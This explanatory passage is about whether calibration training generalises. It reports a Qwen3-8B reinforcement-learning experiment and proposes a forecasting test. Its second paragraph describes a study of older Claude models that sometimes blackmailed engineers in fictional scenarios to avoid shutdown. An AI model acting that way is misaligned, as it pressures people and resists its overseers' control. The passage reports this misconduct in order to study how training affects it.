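Training on factual questions might not improve forecasts. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the match between Qwen3-8B's confidence scores and its consistency to 0.75 on the kind of question used in training, but the average match across all ten question sets fell from 0.54 to 0.51. When the model also learned to predict how well its scores would match, the match reached 0.85 on the kind used in training and 0.83 on average. Good results on one kind of question are therefore weak evidence of good results on others, although some training methods carry over much better.

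Research on a different behaviour suggests the same. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied older Claude models that had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misconduct on one such test to about zero. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits.

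By analogy, a model might learn more from examples that explain why a date needs evidence than from thousands of answers with corrected hedges. This is conjecture, because Kutasov and colleagues studied misconduct, not calibration. Developers could test it by training one copy of a model on each kind of example, using only factual questions. They could then ask both copies about events due within 90 days, have readers translate each reply into a probability that the event will happen by a given deadline, and score those probabilities once the outcomes are known.
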